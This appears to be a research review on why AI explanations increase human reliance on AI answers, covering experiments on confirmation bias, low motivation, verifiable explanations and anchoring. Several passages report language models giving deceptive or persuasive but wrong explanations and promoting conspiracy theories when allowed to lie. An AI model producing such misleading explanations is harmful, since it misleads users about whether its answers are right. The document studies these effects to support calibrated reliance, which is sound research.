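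A proper test would ask participants for their answer, how sure they are of it, and what they believe about the relevant facts before the AI's answer can influence them. For the passport question, participants might say whether the country would admit the traveller, and then whether they think a six-month rule applies everywhere. The researchers would then randomly assign whether the AI agrees with the participant and whether it explains its answer. A language model can argue for either answer, so the explanations could be equally good on both sides.

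Random assignment matters because people who agree with an AI in ordinary use differ from those who don't. When the AI is right, for example, those who agree with it tend to know more about the subject. If the confirmation bias account is correct, the explanation should have a large effect on people the AI agreed with and little or none on the others.

Counting accepted answers would not reveal this, because people who already agree with the AI almost always keep their answer. In the student experiment, participants switched away from their first choice in only 0.68% of the cases where the AI had agreed with it, so no explanation could have raised acceptance in those cases by more than 0.68 percentage points. Researchers therefore also need to measure confidence, and to compare odds instead of percentage points, because confidence has a ceiling too.

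Suppose that without an explanation, participants who agreed with the AI give its answer a 90% chance of being correct, and those who disagreed give it a 40% chance. If an explanation raises these figures to 95% and 58%, it has roughly doubled the odds for both groups, and there is no sign of confirmation bias. If it raises them to 97% and 42%, the odds have grown by a factor of 3.6 for those who agreed and hardly at all for those who disagreed, as we would expect from confirmation bias.

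The ceiling also limits what confirmation bias can explain. If explanations worked only on people who already agreed, they would raise confidence and perhaps trust ratings, but hardly anyone would adopt an answer they would otherwise have rejected. Yet in Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment on health claims, plausible explanations led more people to change sides, including some who had believed the opposite, which confirmation bias can't easily explain.

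Confirmation bias might have more influence outside the laboratory, where a user can do more than accept or reject an answer. A traveller who half-remembers a six-month rule might look up the regulations after a bare "no", but feel sure enough to skip that step after reading three paragraphs that mention the rule. Researchers could test this by letting participants consult the regulations before their final decision and recording how many do so.

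Researchers could also vary the reasons separately from the answer. Two travellers might both expect a "no", one because of the six-month rule and the other because the passport has no blank pages left. If each sees an explanation that gives one of these reasons, chosen at random, both get the answer they expected, but one or both may get a reason they didn't expect. If explanations with the expected reason raise confidence more, the match between the reasons and the user's beliefs must matter. If explanations with either reason raise it equally, agreement with the answer is enough, and the user may not have taken in the reasons at all.

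## Low motivation: checking costs more effort than it seems worth

Reading three paragraphs about passports takes about a minute, while finding the country's own regulations might take twenty. On the low-motivation account, the traveller accepts the chatbot's "no" because checking it doesn't seem worth the effort. An explanation suggests that the answer has some basis, so the traveller feels less need to look up the rule than after a bare "no", even if they have hardly read the paragraphs.

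### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as the result of a choice. They argue that people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with a task against those of simply relying on the AI. In a simplified version of this idea, a user checks an answer when

p × q × L > c

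Here p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and q is the chance that checking would reveal the error. L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the time and effort it takes to find out whether the answer is right. The left side is the loss the user can expect to avoid by checking.

Suppose accepting a wrong "no" would cost the traveller $200 for an urgent renewal they don't need. Looking up the regulations takes 20 minutes, which the traveller values at $10, and would reveal an error, if there is one, four times in five. If the traveller thinks a bare answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, checking saves an expected 0.10 × 0.80 × $200 = $16, so it is worth doing. If three paragraphs of explanation lower that estimate to 5%, the expected saving falls to $8 and the traveller doesn't check.

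An explanation can also make people more likely to check an answer. A more trusting traveller might put the chance of error at 5% from the start and accept the bare answer without checking it. If the explanation links to the exact paragraph of the regulations, checking takes four minutes and costs $2. The expected saving is still $8, so this traveller now checks. At $2, checking is worthwhile unless the traveller puts the chance of error below 1.25%.

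Not checking can be sensible, but it is a mistake if the explanation has lowered p without good reason. If 10% of the chatbot's answers are wrong and it explains them as convincingly as the right ones, the first traveller gives up an expected $6 by not checking.

A dislike of effort can't by itself explain why explanations raise acceptance, because users who dislike checking will dislike it just as much after a bare answer. The explanation has to change something in the rule, most plausibly p, the perceived chance of an error. The account therefore needs a reason why a barely read explanation would make an error seem less likely.

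### Empty reasons at the copying machine

People who give a reason usually have a decent one, so listeners may develop a habit of responding to the form of a reason without attending to its content. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested this on 120 people at a university copying machine in New York. As each person was about to start copying, an experimenter asked to use the machine first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and the rest a placebic reason ("because I have to make copies"), which has the form of a reason but adds no information. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

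| People who agreed | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The placebic reason worked as well as the real one for small favours, but no better than giving no reason for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people agree out of habit when they hear a reason, but consider what the reason is once agreeing takes some effort. This fits the cost-benefit rule, since people have more to lose by agreeing to a large favour without thinking.

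This famous result comes from small groups. 15 people heard the small request with no reason, and another 15 heard it with the placebic one. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculates that the placebic reason raised agreement by 33 percentage points for small favours, with a standard error of 14. Across favours of both sizes, the increase was 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The claim that empty reasons work only for small favours depends on the difference between the small-favour and large-favour effects. That difference is 33 points with a standard error of 19, so it could easily be due to chance.

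*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), a partial replication, found that people at copying machines did respond to the content of a reason. They agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. Two further studies in the paper failed to reproduce the 1978 result, although their wording and conditions differed from the original. Langer's team replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". That is probably true, but hard to test unless researchers can predict when people will pay attention.

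In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations can affect trust in an intelligent system about as much as real ones. This suggests that users may also respond to the mere presence of a reason. But the real explanations might have contained little that users could apply, so even careful readers would have had no reason to prefer them. The finding is also about trust, not reliance.

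By contrast, Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment on health claims found that implausible explanations moved people hardly any further than a verdict with no explanation. However, an irrelevant explanation may be less persuasive than an empty one, because a remark about cats is likely to make readers wonder, while a sentence that restates the answer is easy to read past.

### Mazes with easy and difficult explanations

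Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so people could check the answer by following the route.

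The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest ones, which were 50 by 50 squares. The researchers suggest that checking the route saved little work on mazes people could easily solve themselves, but a great deal on large ones.

The explanation also had to be easy to use. When the researchers replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong suggestions, about as many as with no explanation. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw this version.

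People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, in an experiment where 114 people solved some large mazes for one cent each and other large mazes for 50 cents each. In another experiment, people could give up part of a 100-credit reward for an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted route on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

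These results are good evidence that people respond to the effort and rewards of checking, but weaker evidence that explanations raise trust by discouraging checks, because none of the explanations in the mazes increased overreliance. If the mere presence of an explanation reassured people, the written directions should have reassured them, since they are tedious to trace through a large maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise infer that the directions did not act as an extra signal to trust the AI. But participants had practised with the AI beforehand and seen it make mistakes, which may have made them harder to reassure.

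The highlighted routes were also unusually good explanations, because they exposed every error. A chart of SHAP values is quick to read but may reveal nothing about whether the answer is right. It can therefore lower p without making the answer easier to verify.

Two years earlier, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had tested "cognitive forcing" designs, which make users think first, in a task about food choices. One design had users answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but also made people accept fewer correct answers. At least part of the change was therefore an acceptance shift towards caution. People also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing makes relying on the AI take more time or effort. For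 example, a compulsory wait reduces the time a user would save by accepting an answer at once.

### How closely people read explanations

Reading times suggest that users often pay little attention to explanations. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropouts, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases, and most people missed an instruction hidden in an explanation. Half of all final decisions took under six seconds.

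Final decisions that took less than two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. People may have spent less time on easy cases, as the cost-benefit rule predicts, so the comparison can't show whether reading more would have helped them.

However, people were also most likely to switch to the AI's answer after seeing the kinds of explanation they spent longest on. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long to make their final decision with highlights, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 4.0 times with text. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, a bar chart multiplied the odds of switching to its answer by about five and text by 6.5, while highlights had no significant effect. All three formats conveyed the same kind of information, so if people needed only to see that an explanation was there, highlights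 should have worked about as well as text.

This is only suggestive evidence that reading persuades people. Text takes longer to read than highlights, but it may persuade for some other reason, such as looking more like an argument. The estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for text of about 2 to 22.

Spending longer on an explanation did not necessarily help people judge it. Participants with no experience of AI who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. They may have read uncritically, or the text may have contained nothing to expose the errors.

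### People who enjoy thinking

If low motivation makes explanations persuasive, people who enjoy mental effort should be harder to persuade. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it by asking people how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the trait would change the effect of explanations on large mazes. They found no support for this, though an exploratory analysis found a difference on medium mazes.

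Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found nearly the opposite of what one would expect from low motivation. They reanalysed data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications with an AI's help. Some had seen feature-based explanations, and others had seen rules or broader summaries of the model. When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, people low in need for cognition copied its answer about 11% of the time with feature-based explanations and 28% with rules or summaries. For people high in need for cognition, the figures were about 24% and 17%.

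This result is based on 133 decisions and is only just significant (p = .041). The percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's regression table, which implies that people in the hiring task copied the AI between 62% and 81% of the time. The differences are in the same direction, though. The analysis left out people who saw no explanation, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation increased overreliance.

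*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (2025), by the same researchers, reports the full loan experiment, which had 288 participants. They found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with low and high need for cognition. Overall, the trait seems to be a poor guide to who will check an AI's answer. It may also be a poor measure of motivation on a particular task, since someone who enjoys puzzles may not care whether a stranger gets a loan.

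### Evidence that people respond to the content

Paying for accuracy does not seem to remove the effects of explanations. Bansal and colleagues and Palod and colleagues both paid participants for correct judgements, yet explanations still tended to make people accept more answers. This counts against low motivation as a cause only if the reward was large enough to justify checking. A participant in Palod's experiment who expected half the answers to be wrong, and who could find every error, would gain an average of 12.5 cents by checking one (0.5 × 1 × 25 cents). That is little pay for working through a physics problem from an entrance exam. Most participants couldn't have solved the problem, so their chance of finding an error (q) was close to zero and even a large reward might have changed little.

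*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that readers take in an explanation's content. Participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. Some verdicts came with an explanation written by GPT-3. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points, and a misleading explanation raised it by another 0.32 (p = .009).

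The researchers also sorted the explanations by whether the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. In the traveller's case, "this country requires six months of validity" would settle the question, but "many countries require six months" would not. Among misleading explanations for false headlines, belief was 0.35 points lower when the explanation failed this test than when it passed (p = .02). People who responded only to the presence of a reason would have reacted to both kinds the same way.

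The evidence on logic is limited because it comes from only the 300 people who saw explanations of headlines. The experiment's total of 1,192 participants, reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), also includes people who rated trivia statements. The headlines came with only 28 misleading explanations, so the illogical ones might have been less believable for other reasons. For true headlines, which the misleading explanations described as false, logic made no significant difference (p = .13), and the illogical explanations were estimated to be slightly more persuasive.

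Danry and colleagues gave participants a short test of how well they resist an obvious but wrong first answer. People with higher scores were not significantly less affected by misleading explanations. If explanations worked mainly because people didn't bother to think, those who tend to think twice should have been less affected. But a headline is hard to check by thought alone, and the participants may have had no other information about it.

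### Raising the reward and recording the checks

A test of the low-motivation account could vary both the reward and the effort of checking. Participants might judge whether a chatbot's answers about entry rules are correct, when half are wrong, and earn either one cent or one dollar per correct decision. The regulation that settles each question would take either one click or a five-minute search to find. Some participants would see only the answer, some would also see a real explanation, and others a placebic one, such as "The country will refuse you entry because you do not meet its entry requirements."

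If low motivation is the main cause, both real and placebic explanations should make people accept more wrong answers when the reward is small and checking is slow. A larger reward or a quicker check should shrink this effect, and the placebic explanation should lose most or all of its influence. That would resemble the pattern in the copying machine study, but with enough participants to rule out chance. If people are instead responding to the content, the real explanation should keep its advantage over the placebic one when the reward is larger, and might even become more persuasive because people would read it more closely.

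Researchers would also need to record who opens the regulation. The invented figures below, all for wrong answers, show why acceptance rates alone are not enough.

| Condition | Users who check | Accept after checking | Accept without checking | Accept overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 40% | 10% | 70% | 46% |
| Explanation that discourages checking | 20% | 10% | 70% | 58% |
| Explanation that persuades people who don't check | 40% | 10% | 90% | 58% |

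An explanation can raise overreliance from 46% to 58% either by halving the number of people who check the answer or by convincing more of those who don't check. Researchers can tell which happened only if they record who checked.

If users checked less when given an explanation, authority could still be the cause, because users who take the chatbot for an expert will also see less need to check. The placebic explanation helps separate authority from low motivation because a sentence that merely restates the answer hardly sounds expert. If it reduced checking as much as a real explanation did, deference to an apparent expert would be a less likely cause.

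Another group could see the regulation beside every answer, whether or not they wanted to check it. If explanations still made this group accept more wrong answers, reluctance to look up the regulation could not be the reason. Showing everyone in the group the regulation also avoids having to compare people who chose to open citations with people who didn't, since those who opened them may have already distrusted the answer.

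Reading time is harder to interpret than a record of checks. Someone who spends a minute on an explanation may be studying it, struggling with it or distracted. People who know that researchers are timing them may also read more carefully than usual, as Spillner and colleagues note about their own work. They plan to try letting users choose whether to see an explanation. That would show who wanted one, but if users had to click to see it, the click would add a little effort.

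## Good reasons: the explanation gives users real evidence

An explanation may also raise trust because it gives people a good reason to believe the answer. A chatbot that has found the right entry rule can quote it and apply it to the traveller's dates. One that has the rule wrong may have to invent a source, skip a step or say something inconsistent. If right answers are easier to explain well than wrong ones, a good explanation is evidence that the answer is right, and readers who trust the answer more because of it are reasoning properly.

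### When a good explanation is evidence

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about entry rules and gets 70 right. Its explanations convince readers for 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Readers see 68 convincing explanations, and 56 of them support right answers. An answer with a convincing explanation therefore has an 82% chance of being right, compared with 44% (14 out of 32) for an answer with an unconvincing one. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a convincing explanation favours a right answer, is 80 ÷ 40 = 2.

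A second chatbot also gets 70 answers right, but it explains its wrong answers as convincingly as its right ones, so a convincing explanation from it has a likelihood ratio of 1.

| Chatbot | Right answers explained convincingly | Wrong answers explained convincingly | Chance of being right after a convincing explanation | Chance of being right after a weak explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 40% | 82% | 44% |
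| Second | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |

Overreliance can rise even if the reader reasons correctly, so a rise in accepted wrong answers does not prove bias. If the first chatbot gave no explanations, a traveller who acts only on answers at least 75% likely to be right would accept none of its answers. With explanations, the same traveller would accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

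However, if readers already know how accurate the chatbot is, explanations shouldn't raise their average confidence in its answers. Their confidence should rise to 82% for some answers and fall to 44% for others, but the average across all answers should stay at 70%. People who feel surer after nearly every explanation are overrating the explanations, unless they have learned from them that the chatbot is more accurate than they thought.

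Trusting good explanations can also be sensible in daily life but cause mistakes in an experiment. Researchers often have a model argue as well as it can for wrong answers, as Sergeeva and colleagues did with health claims, and this moves the likelihood ratio towards 1. Participants who are used to a ratio of 2 will then accept too many wrong answers.

### Whether wrong answers are harder to explain

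In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. One group saw only the claims, and another also read GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation. When the verdict was right, people who read it judged 87% of claims correctly, compared with 61% for people who saw only the claims. When it was wrong, they judged 35% correctly, compared with 49%.

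The explanations clearly misled people, but they also seem to have informed them. Readers agreed with the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. Among people who had no help and never saw the AI's verdicts, answers matched 61% of the right verdicts and 51% of the wrong ones. If readers had been no better than this group at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, accepting 87% of the right verdicts would have meant accepting about 81% of the wrong ones. This evidence is rough because each group had only 16 people. The experiment also had no group that saw the verdict without an explanation, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict.

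People who judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation had most often (40.7%) noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim said that a man had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York. GPT-3.5 wrote that this was false, but also that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Another group read arguments for and against each claim, but sometimes both supported the same conclusion because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the wrong side.

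Newer models may leave fewer such clues. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, bare hints moved people from true to false beliefs as easily as from false to true, while conversations persuaded people more when the claim was true. We would expect this difference if explanations give users real evidence, because a bare hint contains no reasons to assess. But in another of the paper's experiments, true claims had a significant advantage only when humans, not language models, did the persuading.

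*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth when models were allowed to lie. People a model had tried to talk into a conspiracy theory reported more trust in AI than people it had tried to talk out of one. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Wrong answers may therefore be hard to defend only when a model sticks to the facts, and a chatbot that gives a wrong answer by mistake can still invent facts to support it.

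### Law-school questions and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) provides the strongest evidence that explanations can help people both accept an AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. In one of its experiments, 80 students with science and engineering backgrounds each answered ten difficult LSAT questions and earned 10 shekels for every correct answer. They saw suggestions from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of the ten questions. The researchers divided the students into four groups of 20. "Recovery" in the table means that a participant chose the correct answer after the AI suggested a wrong one.

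| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Recovery rose by 20 percentage points with ChatGPT-5's explanations (95% confidence interval about 5 to 35, treating every answer as independent). It would have fallen if the explanations had only made students more willing to accept ChatGPT-5's answers. The paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error, but the differences are large enough to take seriously.

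We can't calculate d' because the paper doesn't report how often students accepted the AI's wrong answers, but d' very probably rose. Otherwise, students who saw only the answer would have had to accept fewer than 20% of the wrong suggestions and, when they rejected one, mostly pick a different wrong answer.

The explanations may have worked so well because they covered more than the AI's choice. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options and showed students the text unedited. When the AI chose wrongly, students could presumably still read something useful about the correct option. They still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Students with explanations beat the AI's score of 60%, but the experiment had no unaided group, so they may have done no better than they would have alone.

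The results were different for RAVEN puzzles, in which people choose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Among 100 students, accuracy was 24.6% without AI and 53.5% to 60.5% with it. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Students who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. This was the lowest recovery rate of any group, but the differences between groups were not significant (p = .055).

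Another 27 students solved RAVEN puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw an explanation or heatmap. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation (p = .010). If the explanation had given them real evidence, their accuracy should have risen too.

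The researchers suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. But the prompts also differed. For the puzzles, the researchers asked the model to explain only the option it picked as best, so students read a case for one answer instead of comments on all of them. The two tasks also used different models, so we can't tell from the experiments which of these differences mattered.

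### Explanations that let users verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld think most explanations can't help people and AI together do better than either could alone, because those explanations show how the AI reached its answer, not whether the answer is right.

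Fok and Weld's main example is a maze with a highlighted route, as in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments. If the question is instead which of three exits is nearest, a route to the AI's chosen exit provides little evidence, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation would fail, but that showing the shortest routes to all three exits would succeed. The LSAT and RAVEN results fit this prediction, since comments on every option helped and an argument for one option did not.

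Highlighted words in a film review are closer to the single route. An AI might call a review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, though the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld call such explanations "plausible but wrong". An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and users may then reject a correct answer or have to solve the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld add that an explanation can be useful for a single decision without describing the AI's real reasoning, as long as it lets the user check the answer.

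To support their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether, in their judgment, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people who saw just the AI's answer and confidence also did better than either alone.

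Fok and Weld found this striking pattern by sorting the studies themselves after the results had been reported. They classed the LSAT arguments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as not allowing verification. ChatGPT-5's comments on the same kind of question later helped students considerably, so the theory holds only if these comments did allow verification. They may have, but it would be circular to conclude this only from the students' improvement. Researchers could avoid this circularity by first showing a separate group some wrong answers with their explanations and timing how long people take to find the errors.

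Fok and Weld's "only" is also too strong in principle. A traveller who can't verify any of the first chatbot's answers could still accept those with convincing explanations and reject the rest. They would then be right 74% of the time, compared with 70% if they accepted everything.

In practice, explanations often fail when users can't verify the answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. No explanation can show for certain that such a prediction is right, because people with the same recorded traits can have different outcomes. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

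Explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not significantly change their accuracy (p = .44). In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept explained answers because the explanations give them better evidence.

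### Evidence next to the explanation

Fok and Weld's argument implies that an explanation should add little when users can already check the answer against its sources. *Show me the evidence*, published in January 2026, can be used to test this. Its 208 participants each saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong, with the AI's certainty given as a percentage. On the same page, they could open two documents that the AI had used as evidence. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

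One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. A control group read only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. The last two columns of the table show the discrimination and acceptance threshold calculated from the paper's averages.

| What participants read | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
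| Verdict and certainty restated | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, and they were almost equally good at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Participants named the documents as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three people never opened a document. In pilot sessions, people had focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict.

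Participants in the control group opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 57% for those who read an explanation of the verdict and 55% for those who read about the uncertainty. This drop in checking had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong verdicts, although the low-motivation account predicts an increase. The explanations quoted or summarised the key passages, so they may have replaced some of the reading without losing the evidence. People who still opened a document could also see when an explanation misused it.

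Si and colleagues' results were less encouraging. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read ten Wikipedia passages judged 54% of claims correctly, but those who also read its explanation judged only 43% correctly. They had far more text to search than people given two documents, and the explanation gave them an easier way to decide. The comparison is loose because choosing to do more research differs from calling a verdict wrong.

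### Testing for better discrimination

If explanations supply real evidence, they should help users tell right answers from wrong ones, raising d' above its level for bare answers. The other four accounts allow acceptance to rise without this improvement. To test this, an experiment could show one group a model's own answers, with the usual proportion of mistakes, and the explanations it would normally give. Another group would see the same answers with explanations from a model told to make the strongest possible case for them. If people respond to real evidence, the ordinary explanations should raise d' more, because explanations written to persuade hide the weakness of the wrong answers.

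An explanation can contain evidence and still fail to raise d', because users may not know enough to recognise the evidence. A traveller who can't read legal language, for example, might learn nothing from a quoted regulation. A higher d' would not rule out the other accounts, because a single explanation can both inform and persuade. It might quote the regulation that settles the question and add confident remarks about airlines and renewal times. The quotation would help users tell right answers from wrong ones, while the remarks would make them more willing to accept both.

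Researchers could estimate how much of a rise in confidence the evidence justifies. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and users find its explanations convincing for 80% of right answers and 64% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/64, or 1.25, so a convincing explanation should raise a user's confidence from 70% to about 74%. If users who know the AI's accuracy become 85% confident after reading one, they are treating the explanation as if its ratio were about 2.4. The evidence would justify about 4 of the 15 percentage points, and something else would have to explain the rest.

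## Seeing the AI's answer first: the anchoring effect as a control

An explanation nearly always comes with an answer, and seeing an answer can change what people think even without an explanation. Psychologists call the influence of a value seen first on a later judgement the anchoring effect. In this section, an "anchor" is a value or answer that somebody sees first, not the method called Anchors, which explains AI answers with short if-then rules.

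The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the anchoring effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In front of participants, they spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

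Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring by proposing that people start from the number they have seen and don't adjust far enough away from it. People can't partly adjust a yes-or-no answer, but it might have a similar effect if they consider it first and give up on the alternative too early. A traveller who accepts a chatbot's "no" after reading three paragraphs of reasons may be responding partly to the "no" itself. If so, a researcher who attributed all of the agreement to the reasons would overestimate their effect.

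### Separating the answer from the explanation

An experiment with four groups could measure each influence. Suppose everyone answers the same yes-or-no questions about entry rules, and the AI is wrong on half of them. The first group never sees the AI's answers, so any agreement with them is a coincidence. The second sees the AI's answers labeled as the results of coin tosses. The third sees the AI's answers alone, and the fourth sees them with an explanation. The figures below are invented.

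| What people see | Agree with correct answers | Agree with wrong answers | What the rise from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70% | 30% | – |
| Answer labelled as random | 74% | 34% | The pull of seeing any answer |
| AI's answer alone | 84% | 48% | The weight people give to the AI as a source |
| AI's answer with an explanation | 91% | 61% | What the explanation adds |

People who see the explanation agree with wrong answers 31 percentage points more often than people with no AI, but the explanation accounts for only 13 of those points. Discrimination (d') is about 1.05 in every row, so in this example each addition makes people more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. An explanation with real evidence could instead raise agreement only with correct answers.

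Labelling the answer as random works only if people believe the label. Researchers could make the label true by tossing a coin for each question and analysing only the cases where the coin gave the AI's answer. Even then, people who see the random label might not behave like the group with no AI, because people have moved their estimates towards advice that researchers had told them was useless.

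The subtraction also assumes that an answer anchors people equally strongly whatever its source. People may look harder for reasons why an answer could be right when it comes from an AI than when it was chosen by a coin flip, so some of the 14 points in the third row could still come from anchoring. An explanation might also strengthen the anchor by repeating the answer. Researchers could check this by repeating the bare answer as often as the explanation does.

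### Time to adjust away from an answer

If people stay near an anchor because adjusting takes effort, more time should help them move away from it. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* with 47 people who predicted whether students would pass a class. Participants saw each student's record and an AI's prediction, and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Participants disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

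The estimated effect was about one percentage point per second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8. But people may judge students better when they have longer, with or without an AI. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't test people without AI predictions at each time limit.

A second experiment, with 479 people, did include a group without AI. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction, people working alone for 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time. People who had the same time and saw the prediction were right only 37.5% of the time. Agreement with the wrong answer therefore rose from about 38% to 62.5%, even though the AI gave no explanation.

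Extra time made little difference here, since people with about 18 seconds were right 36.4% of the time. Accuracy rose to 43.8% when people had 25 seconds and also learned that the AI's confidence was low. These results cast some doubt on extra time as a remedy, and on *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), which treats AI recommendations as anchors and predicts that wrong ones will do more harm when people are rushed.

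### Whether following an AI is anchoring

Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring with an extended version of Bayes' rule:

odds after seeing everything = (evidence in the case)^α × (evidence from the AI's answer)^β × (odds beforehand)^γ

The first two terms are likelihood ratios. For a user who reasons correctly, all three exponents equal 1. In this model, a user with β above 1 gives the AI's answer too much weight, which is anchoring, and a user with γ above 1 gives their prior beliefs too much weight, which is confirmation bias.

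Suppose a student's record is three times as likely for someone who fails as for someone who passes, but the AI predicts a pass. The user had no view beforehand and knows the AI is right 70% of the time. The odds of a pass are then 1/3 × 7/3, or about 0.8, so the user should predict a fail. With β = 2, the odds become 1/3 × (7/3)², or about 1.8, and the user follows the AI. But a user with β = 1 who believes the AI is right 85% of the time also follows it, because the odds are 1/3 × 17/3, or about 1.9. Only the user with β = 2 has reasoned incorrectly.

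Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases to match, but its predictions were right only 58% of the time in the main part of the first experiment. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that participants were making reasonable use of what the researchers had told them. He adds that rates of disagreement can't show whether people adjust away from the AI's answer or defer to it unless they see a clear reason not to.

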